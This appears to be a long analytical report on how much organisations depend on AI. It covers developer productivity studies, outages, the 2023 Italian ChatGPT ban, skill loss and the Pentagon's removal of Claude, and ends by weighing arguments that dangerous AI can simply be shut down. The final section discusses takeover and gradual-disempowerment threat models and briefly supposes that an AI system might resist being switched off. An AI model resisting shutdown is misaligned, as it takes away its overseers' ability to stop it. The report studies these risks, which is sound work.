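Releases, the versions that developers package for others to use, rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. The last column below shows how much a developer would lose by going back to the level before AI.

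| Measure | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with before | Loss on returning to the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94 per cent |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64 per cent |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33 per cent |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23 per cent |

AI can therefore account for more than 90% of a developer's code while fewer than a quarter of the releases depend on it. Users would hardly miss some of those releases. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

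The last column assumes that developers can still work as fast as they used to, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means neither can easily replace the other. In a simplified version with a single stage, where code (A) and human review (H) count equally and both start at 1, output is ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2) raised to the power −1/3. Doubling the code raises output by only 21 per cent, and even unlimited code can't raise it by more than 26 per cent. Halving the code, however, cuts output by 39 per cent.

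So even if AI has raised developers' output only slightly, losing it could lower their output a lot. Developers who could still write code at their old speed would return to their old output. But if they had become half as fast without AI, they would produce much less than they did before adopting it, and they would have far more code to maintain, much of which they had never read closely.

The study is a limited guide to dependence. Its main data come from public projects, so it provides little evidence about the internal software of banks or hospitals, and it could measure quality only indirectly. It also measured the effects of developers adopting AI, and a sudden withdrawal might not simply reverse those effects.

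Most existing software would keep running if AI were withdrawn, except programs that call on a model each time somebody uses them and coding agents halfway through a job. Delays would matter most for urgent repairs. Website owners had only hours to install the PHP fixes in October 2026, and developers who couldn't write or check a repair quickly without AI would have had to leave their sites closed for longer.

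### Logistics

Logistics firms depend heavily on software, but much of it doesn't use language models. UPS began using ORION, a program that searches for short routes through its drivers' stops, about a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Other programs forecast next week's orders from past sales. Neither kind of program needs a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a failure at those companies would normally not affect delivery routes or warehouse stock levels.

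A fault in the routing software itself could stop a depot, as with the warehouse that can ship only 4,000 orders by hand. But that dependence is older than generative AI, so it shouldn't be included in estimates of the disruption from removing a dangerous language model.

Official surveys suggest that transport firms have been relatively slow to adopt AI. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the national Census results, places transport among the lagging sectors. Wholesalers also trail the US economy as a whole, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). In Europe, 11.2 per cent of transport and storage businesses used AI in 2024, compared with 13.5 per cent of all businesses, according to official figures cited in Inzonex's *State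 of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*. These surveys cover AI in general, including uses such as forecasting programs, so the share of firms that rely on language models may be lower.

Logistics firms that use language models use them mostly for office work, such as reading emailed orders, drafting quotations and telling customers where their parcels are. If the models were switched off, lorries that were already loaded would carry on. Clerks would have to take over the messages, and some goods might wait at a port because their paperwork was unfinished. How much disruption this caused would depend on how many clerks the firm still employed, which the adoption surveys don't show.

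### Customer service

AI customer-service agents can stop within seconds, and keeping them running depends heavily on the arrangements around the model. Intercom sells an agent called Fin, which answers questions on behalf of other companies. According to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025), a fault at an outside model provider in June 2025 caused slow answers and errors for 18 minutes, and Intercom moved Fin to another provider. Customers still had the service during the switch.

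IsDown's *Fin Performance Degradation* (2026) describes a milder failure in February 2026, when Fin passed more questions than usual to human staff for 48 minutes. This fallback works as intended if enough staff are available. If an AI agent normally handles two thirds of a company's questions and the company employs only enough people for the rest, a complete failure triples their work.

On 14 April 2026 a database fault left Fin unable to answer in Intercom's American region. The incident lasted 3.8 hours, although a partial repair restored answers to new conversations after about an hour. IsDown's *Fin is experiencing issues* (2026) reports that callers to the voice version fared worst, because it could not transfer them to a person and ended their calls with an error message. The companies may have had staff available, but callers could reach them only through the system that had failed.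 Intercom (2026) reports that a week later Fin failed to answer some conversations at about 8 per cent of its customers. The language model did not cause the database fault, so even a perfectly reliable model would not have prevented it.

Many people still know how to do call-centre work. Call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million, according to figures from the economist Torsten Slok reported by Fortune (2026). The figures cover a single country, which may have gained work that others lost. These workers are also already busy with other callers. A company that has dismissed its staff could probably hire a call centre within weeks or months, but it would struggle to do so on the day its AI agent failed.

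### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied loss of access to a language model occurred in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April over privacy concerns. It lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Some Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. Economists have used GitHub records to check whether developers' output fell, and have reached three quite different answers.

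Within weeks, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky produced the most alarming estimate, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared over 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. They suggested that people had spent those two days finding ways round the ban.

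Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which analyses more than 36,000 users. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, using Austria, France and Spain as the control group. This time, they found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, although this group did slightly less routine work such as fixing faults. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban.

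*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a moderate loss instead. The study followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ChatGPT ban, during the ban, and for four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent, roughly what a developer would lose by stopping half an hour early each day. Uptake of new programming languages also fell by 8.4 per cent.

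The studies disagree partly because they differ in length. The shorter one covered four days, which is too few to show a project gradually falling behind and leaves more room for chance. The studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a developer did a given kind of work on a given day, so their measure would miss a drop from ten commits a day to nine. Bonabi and colleagues combined counts of new projects, commits and proposed changes, which would include such a drop.

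These differences do not explain everything. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised productivity most among beginners, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without it. Perhaps beginners at first saved the time they had been spending on ChatGPT's wrong answers and only later missed its help, but neither study shows this. The estimate of a 50 per cent fall deserves the least weight because its authors replaced it with one based on a much larger sample.

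Even a correct estimate for 2023 would probably be too low for 2026. The ban covered only ChatGPT, and developers could still reach it by disguising their location or use the AI coding tool GitHub Copilot instead. At the time, people mostly used ChatGPT to ask questions. Developers who now hand whole jobs to agents would presumably lose more if all the agents became unavailable at once.

### Four days without a language model

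In a small, more recent study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 frequent users in South Korea to go without any language model for four consecutive working days. Those who found this too hard could install software that blocked the models' websites. Participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed each afterwards for about an hour. One recruit did not follow the rules, which left ten: six university students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior programmer and a private English teacher.

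The participants kept working, but more slowly, and they accepted poorer results. One stopped polishing her English in emails to her professor. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and the English teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Several disliked having to ask colleagues for help, though two found people more helpful than the models. Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more their own.

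A few participants described tasks they could no longer do, or had never learned to do. The junior programmer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. Her case suggests that people avoid giving up AI when they need it most.

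The study can't show how much output the group lost, because Oh and colleagues did not measure it or follow a comparison group. They chose people who already relied heavily on the models, so a typical office worker would probably have coped better. But the participants had warning and could quit at any time, so losing the models unexpectedly before an important deadline could have been much worse.

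### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages at one provider are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, according to *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026). Published accounts of the timing differ by a few minutes. The times below are Pacific and draw on Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

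| Provider | Start | Recovery | Products | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.23 a.m. | 9.16 a.m. | Claude's website, the connection for customers' own software, Claude Code, Claude Cowork | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | 6.30 a.m. | 10.07 a.m. | Grok's website, phone apps, connection for customers' software, Grok on the social network X | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
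| OpenAI | 7.43 a.m. | Fix at 8.17 a.m., with more errors later | ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | A routing error |

The failures came during working hours, mid-morning on the American east coast and afternoon in Europe. Ticong calculates that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That period runs from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery, although OpenAI says it fixed the routing error after 34 minutes. A copy of OpenAI's incident log, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), lists the incident as open until 9.55 a.m. but minor. Some people could therefore have used ChatGPT for part of the 93 minutes.

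Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged a failure, and CircleID found no matching entry in its record of cloud incidents. Three is therefore a better count of affected providers than four.

The outages at SpaceXAI and Anthropic may have had a common cause. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the outage there, and Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other. But Anthropic has not said that the Memphis outage caused its own, and it rents computers from other companies too.

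ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, which OpenAI attributed to a routing error. ITPro mentions speculation on X that people who had lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, much as the extra load tripped one power line after another near Niagara in 1965. This is possible, but nobody has published evidence of a surge large enough to cause such an error. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failure of their cloud services that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said it was working normally.

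Customers whose fallback for Claude was ChatGPT lost both for a while, whether or not the causes were connected. Having accounts with several providers helps only if at least one is working. Ticong adds that software built for one provider won't switch to another unless somebody has set this up beforehand.

There is little evidence that the outages caused serious disruption. The OECD's AI-generated *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) says that thousands of users were affected but that no physical harm was reported. User reports to one monitoring service peaked at 185 an hour for Claude, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), though most people whose chatbot fails never report it. The University of Iowa noticed no direct effect on its campus during an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, but its notice is undated and may refer to another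 day.

An analyst at the research firm Forrester told ITPro that AI was becoming part of companies' operating infrastructure and that even short interruptions could spread from team to team. He was describing a possible effect, and neither ITPro nor Ticong names a business that had to stop work on 3 September. Nobody seems to have measured the lost hours, so small losses across many offices could have gone unnoticed.

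OpenAI had a longer failure six weeks earlier. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for businesses had trouble between 7.44 a.m. and 2.26 p.m. (OpenAI, 2026). A maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted the network in one region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic protection against attacks caused a second disruption. The protection made the failure worse, as the relay had in 1965, but people could still use other companies' models.

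### Are people losing the skills they would need?

It is hard to tell from short outages whether people's skills are fading, because they can wait for service to return. Researchers have tested these skills directly, and their results suggest that a longer outage would be harder to cope with.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, half of them with access to an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant's users had finished the task only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked it to explain things did better than those who just let it write the code, so the damage depended partly on how they used it. The programmers had failed to acquire a new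 skill rather than lost an old one, which matters more for organisations that expect today's juniors to become the experts who can work without AI.

AI can also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. About ten minutes with an AI assistant made people perform worse and more likely to give up once they lost access to it. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so the effect probably has more to do with motivation than with knowledge. It might wear off within a day, but it could still matter in the first hours of an outage.

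The most worrying evidence comes from experienced doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. If AI caused the fall, switching it off would leave patients worse off than before it arrived, the same danger that programmers face in the simplified model.

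The study does not prove that AI caused the fall, because it did not assign patients to examinations at random. The doctors may have been busier or have seen different patients in the later period. The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI, and the plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. None of these three studies tested whether practice would restore the skill. If a few months of practice were enough, a manager with a year's notice of a planned switch-off could retrain people.

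### Where dependence amounts to apraxia

Customer service comes closest to apraxia, but only at the level of a single company. An AI agent is a significant link if it handles nearly all of a company's customer questions and customers can reach staff only through it. If the agent fails, the company's customer service can stop completely even though its telephones and computers still work. The whole sector would not stop, because many companies use people, different software or both, but a failure at a large shared provider could disrupt many companies at once.

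If AI were switched off, most programs it had written would keep running, but a company whose product relies on somebody else's model could lose its entire service. Software development would slow down, though anyone without an urgent repair to make could probably tolerate that for a few days. Over several months, the outcome would depend on how many developers could still understand and change the code by hand. Students who have never written a program without ChatGPT already lack that ability.

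Most logistics firms would find losing language models an administrative nuisance, but losing the older programs that plan routes or run warehouses could paralyse a depot, as it could have before 2022. This distinction may blur as firms give AI agents control over orders and stock, because a single failure could then stop both messages and deliveries.

Office workers who lose access to their AI models do less work, or do it worse or later, but none of this is apraxia. The Polish doctors likewise kept examining patients without AI, though they may have missed more adenomas.

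All this evidence dates quickly. The Italian studies concern a chatbot from 2023, and even the adoption surveys from the spring of 2026 predate several generations of more capable models. Official surveys would be more useful if they also covered how long firms could keep serving customers without AI, and how many of their staff had done the job by hand in the past year.

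## What happened when the US military was ordered to remove Claude?

In 2026, the US Department of Defense took about seven months to remove Anthropic's Claude, roughly five weeks longer than it had allowed. Adoption surveys don't show how long it takes an organisation to give up an AI model it relies on, but this case gives one example. Nobody has reported that military operations stopped. However, other companies' models replaced Claude, so the military still had AI doing the same work.

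The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human involvement. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries.

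### How Claude became embedded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the ban. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the government's classified networks. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) explains that it got there through a partnership with Amazon and the defence software company Palantir. Defense One (2026) counted one other large language model on those networks in February, but it was not a frontier model.

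Palantir also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven used prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Unlike finished code, a prompt needs a model to process it, and Palantir's developers had designed these prompts for Claude.

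Claude had a limited role in the military's targeting system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons. Without Claude, analysts would have had more to read, but the military's weapons would still have worked.

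Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, was alarmed by how much the military depended on Claude. American forces had used it in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael told Fortune (2026) that it made him wonder what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next raid. He described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised they had no alternative.

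Part of this fear was mistaken, because the military, unlike most customers, had its own copies of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter them or shut them down. It was more plausible that Claude would refuse a request, because training can make a model do so without anyone intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the military used a version with fewer restrictions.

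Winner described people who keep a system running because they dread a stoppage. The same dread led Michael to look for other suppliers instead.

### How long people thought it would take

Shortly before the ban, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). Another official said rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work, which would complicate a sudden switch. Defense One's sources thought the military would need months to get such a powerful tool back on its classified networks.

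Hegseth allowed six months for what he called a "seamless transition". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, which made the deadline 1 September. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate, telling Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

Hegseth's figure was a deadline and Saunders's described the approval of a whole new system, so they are not really competing forecasts. If every system that used Claude had needed that approval, the military could not have finished before the spring of 2027. It finished much sooner, perhaps because it could often put a new model into a system that already had most of its approvals.

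### Why it was slow

Replacing the model itself takes minutes. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of the ban. Most of the delay came from what the military had built around Claude and from the people who used it.

Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, according to one of Jeans and Stone's sources. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers faced losing agents they had created to search huge amounts of data. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so switching models means retesting each prompt and often rewriting it. One contractor complained to Reuters that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

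Each replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". In May, Michael told a conference that he could not simply have turned on a few other models, because connecting to classified systems takes so much work (Defense One, 2026).

Staff had to learn the new models' weaknesses as well. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to check, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while a new model made different ones. The change could cause errors even after the new model was working properly, and these would be harder to notice than a system that had stopped.

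Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering ways to remove Claude that would let them bring it back quickly.

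Betting on a settlement was more reasonable than it looked from outside. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed its chief executive about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hopes of a settlement could easily have revived in September, when the commerce secretary said Anthropic was "back on the right side". But Michael publicly reaffirmed the ban the next day (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

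The technical work probably needed less than seven months, because some people were waiting. Parts of the military moved faster. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026).

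### Agencies that stopped within days

The six months Trump allowed applied only to departments such as the Pentagon. He told the other agencies to stop immediately, and many did. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude on the day of the order, a Friday. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access the following Tuesday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week.

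The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on the Monday it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally an organisation would do that before deciding to switch something off. The court's order records what the agencies did but not how it affected their work, so it can't establish that stopping at once was harmless. It does show that the same model can be easy to block in one organisation and take months to remove from another. The civilian agencies presumably used Claude mostly for office work, on networks where they could get a rival model more easily.

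### Claude in the Iran war

The United States was at war with Iran when the removal began, and its military kept using Claude in operations after Trump's order, according to a CBS News report cited in Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026). The order allowed this because it gave the Pentagon time to phase Claude out. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran.

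The Pentagon was therefore fighting a war with a product whose maker it had called an unacceptable threat to national security. Commanders may have depended on Claude so much that stopping mid-campaign seemed worse than carrying on. Or officials may never have thought Claude dangerous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no genuine fear of sabotage. It noted that a few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

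A federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend a separate designation during "an active military conflict", and on 25 September it upheld the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Both explanations may be partly right. Stanley's estimate is good evidence that the military could not have replaced Claude overnight. But if officials had believed that Claude might sabotage an operation, they would hardly have kept using it in one for months. The case therefore shows how long removal takes when officials are fairly relaxed about the system. They might have accepted a much more disruptive stop if they had been frightened of it.

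### When Claude was finally gone

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | State of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude |
| 17 March | 18 | The Pentagon expects to need over a month to start replacing Claude in Iran operations |
| 8 June | 101 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements for classified systems |
| 26 August | 180 | Reports put the removal at 90 per cent |
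| 1 September | 186 | The 180-day deadline passes |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael puts the move at about 90 per cent |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) and the August one from BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report. Michael gave reporters the same figure, 90 per cent, at a defence conference two weeks later. It may not have changed because it was only a rough guess, or because the last tenth was the hardest part. Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and 90 per cent of the users could account for a much smaller share of the work.

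*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. The Pentagon said in early October that it had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the missed deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude.

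Maven was probably the hardest system to change, but Michael gave no date for its move. He said in September that it had happened "months ago", which suggests July at the latest, so the most deeply embedded use of Claude probably took no more than about five months to replace. However, he had good reason to make the change sound easy, and in early June the Pentagon was still testing replacements for its classified systems.

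The Pentagon's statement may not cover everything Anthropic makes. According to news reports that the California court cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider the ban. The case was still open in November, so the military might use Claude again.

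### What replaced it

Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI replaced Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own policy, however, and some military staff and contractors had told Reuters in March that Claude was the best model available. The rival companies had released newer models by September, so both opinions may have been right at the time.

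Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, on 31 August. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. Those limits probably explain most of the gap, rather than differences in model quality, and restoring Claude would not have removed them.

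The removal did create extra work. In March an official told Reuters that staff were using Excel to search large data sets by hand, which Claude had done for them. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost hours or of what Palantir spent on rebuilding Maven. The lack of reported paralysis is not very strong evidence that there was none, because much of the work was secret and the Pentagon had no reason to publicize its failures. A complete stoppage in the middle of a war would have been hard to hide, but the Pentagon could easily have hidden slower or poorer intelligence analysis.

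The military seems to have become more dependent on AI while it was removing Claude. Another official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in work without running it through AI at least once. If that attitude is common, removing all language models would have been harder in October than in February, even though removing any single model had probably become easier.

Michael said in September that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even if the Pentagon had not quarrelled with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The mistake did less harm than it could have because three other companies had models nearly as good as Claude and were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Without them, the order to remove Claude would also have ended most of the work Claude did.

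## What does dependence do to safety arguments that rely on shutting AI down?

The Pentagon had rival models to replace Claude, but people might have to shut down a dangerous AI system even if nothing could replace it. Many people think this would be easy, since somebody can always switch off a computer. Their conclusion that the risk from AI is therefore limited is known as the shutdown-based safety argument.

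Dependence makes shutting AI down more disruptive, but it does not refute safety arguments that rely on a shutdown. People who think a catastrophe is likely should accept the disruption anyway. Those who think one is possible but improbable have a reason to wait for better evidence, though they may wait too long. The disruption also varies enormously, since withdrawing one model affects far less than ending every AI service.

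### The argument at its strongest

The best evidence for the argument is that the most capable models run on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Most customers reach a model over the internet, so its provider can withdraw it from all of them at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, doubt that an off switch is enough, but agree that it is often practical and effective when a model runs on known equipment.

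Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, defends a cautious version of the argument. He told ABC News in December 2024 that people should seriously consider unplugging AI systems once the systems can improve themselves, and that someone should be ready to do it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that nobody is yet in a position to shut AI down. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. They propose building an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI everywhere, for decades if necessary. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want to have the option of one later.

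A shutdown can prevent a catastrophe only if four conditions hold: people notice the danger in time, somebody has the authority and the means to stop the system, that person is willing to do it, and stopping the system prevents the harm. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, a shutdown succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. If dependence reduces the chance that officials are willing from 90 to 30 per cent, the chance of success falls to about 22 per cent, even though the switch works as well as before.

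The other conditions can fail too. Tests may miss behaviour that appears only once people are using a system. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If an AI agent has already sent 10,000 faulty orders to suppliers, switching it off doesn't cancel the orders, and other programs may keep acting on them. A system might also resist being switched off.

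Dependence mainly weakens the willingness to shut a system down. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the machines, and still find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Dependence can also weaken the other conditions. Staff who no longer do a job by hand are probably less likely to notice when the system does it badly, and a supplier may hold the knowledge needed to stop it safely, as happened with Horizon.

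### From *Erewhon* to gradual disempowerment

This objection is older than electronic computers. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar in an imaginary country warns that machines are evolving and will come to rule people. He rejects destroying them all, because without machines people would be "extinct in six weeks". He is imagining an extreme loss, in which people have no knives or clothes and have forgotten how to make any.

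Butler's scholar concludes that people should destroy every machine they can do without, before the machines gain more power over them. His fellow citizens eventually get rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years, after a long argument over whether to keep a type of laundry mangle. The planners in Winner's account saw dependence as a reason never to interfere with a system, but the scholar thinks it calls for interfering early and choosing carefully what to remove.

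In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He didn't discuss what else would stop when the power went off, which was reasonable when there were only a handful of computers and hardly anyone relied on them.

Turing was less reassuring in a lecture the same year, predicting that machines would at some stage take control (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). He referred his audience to *Erewhon*.

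The American mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a different problem in 1960. He warned that a machine may act so fast, and with such irrevocable results, that even people willing to stop it lack the information to intervene before it has finished. This makes dependence more serious, because the machine may finish while officials are still debating the consequences of a shutdown.

Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, gave a blunt version of the dependence objection. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes his argument that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually, he argues, the decisions that keep society running will be too complex for people to make, and people will depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". In his view,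 this need not involve people handing over power or machines seizing it.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage, and it troubled him. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that such changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is little comfort, because people come to depend on a system by getting used to it.

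Kaczynski's early steps are plausible, and people have already taken some of them. But his conclusion that switching off the machines would be suicidal holds only if they perform functions that people need to survive, nobody could perform those functions another way, and nobody could restore an older method before people died. He also treats "the machines" as a single thing to keep or abandon, although people could switch off the ones that manage advertising and keep the ones that manage the water supply.

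*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might take these steps even if they could see where they led. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Workers and employers also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. As a result, the skill people would fall back on can start to disappear before the AI is good enough to do the job.

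Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI companies came to provide most of a state's revenue, the state would need its citizens less and the companies more. The government, which people expect to switch AI off, would then be among those who lose most from a shutdown. Suppose a government raises $5 trillion a year in tax. If 2 per cent of that comes from AI, it loses $50 billion in a six-month shutdown. If 40 per cent does, it loses $1 trillion.

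Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and identifies a shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. A successful halt would interrupt that improvement. But the assumption isn't arbitrary, because Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why firms and states would be reluctant to interrupt it.

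Sienicki and Sienicki accept that dependence can make a shutdown very difficult, but they think people can avoid this with independent fallbacks, staff who keep their expertise, and practice at making the change. They consider the practical ability to take a job back from AI more important than the formal right to do so. Whether people could take the job back is a better question than whether AI "can be switched off", because an organisation can test it.

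### How dependence raises the burden of proof

A simple calculation shows how dependence affects the decision to stop. Let p be the probability that a system will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, L the loss if it does, e the chance that stopping the system prevents that loss, and C the cost of stopping. On average, stopping pays when

p × L × e > C

which means that p must be greater than C ÷ (L × e).

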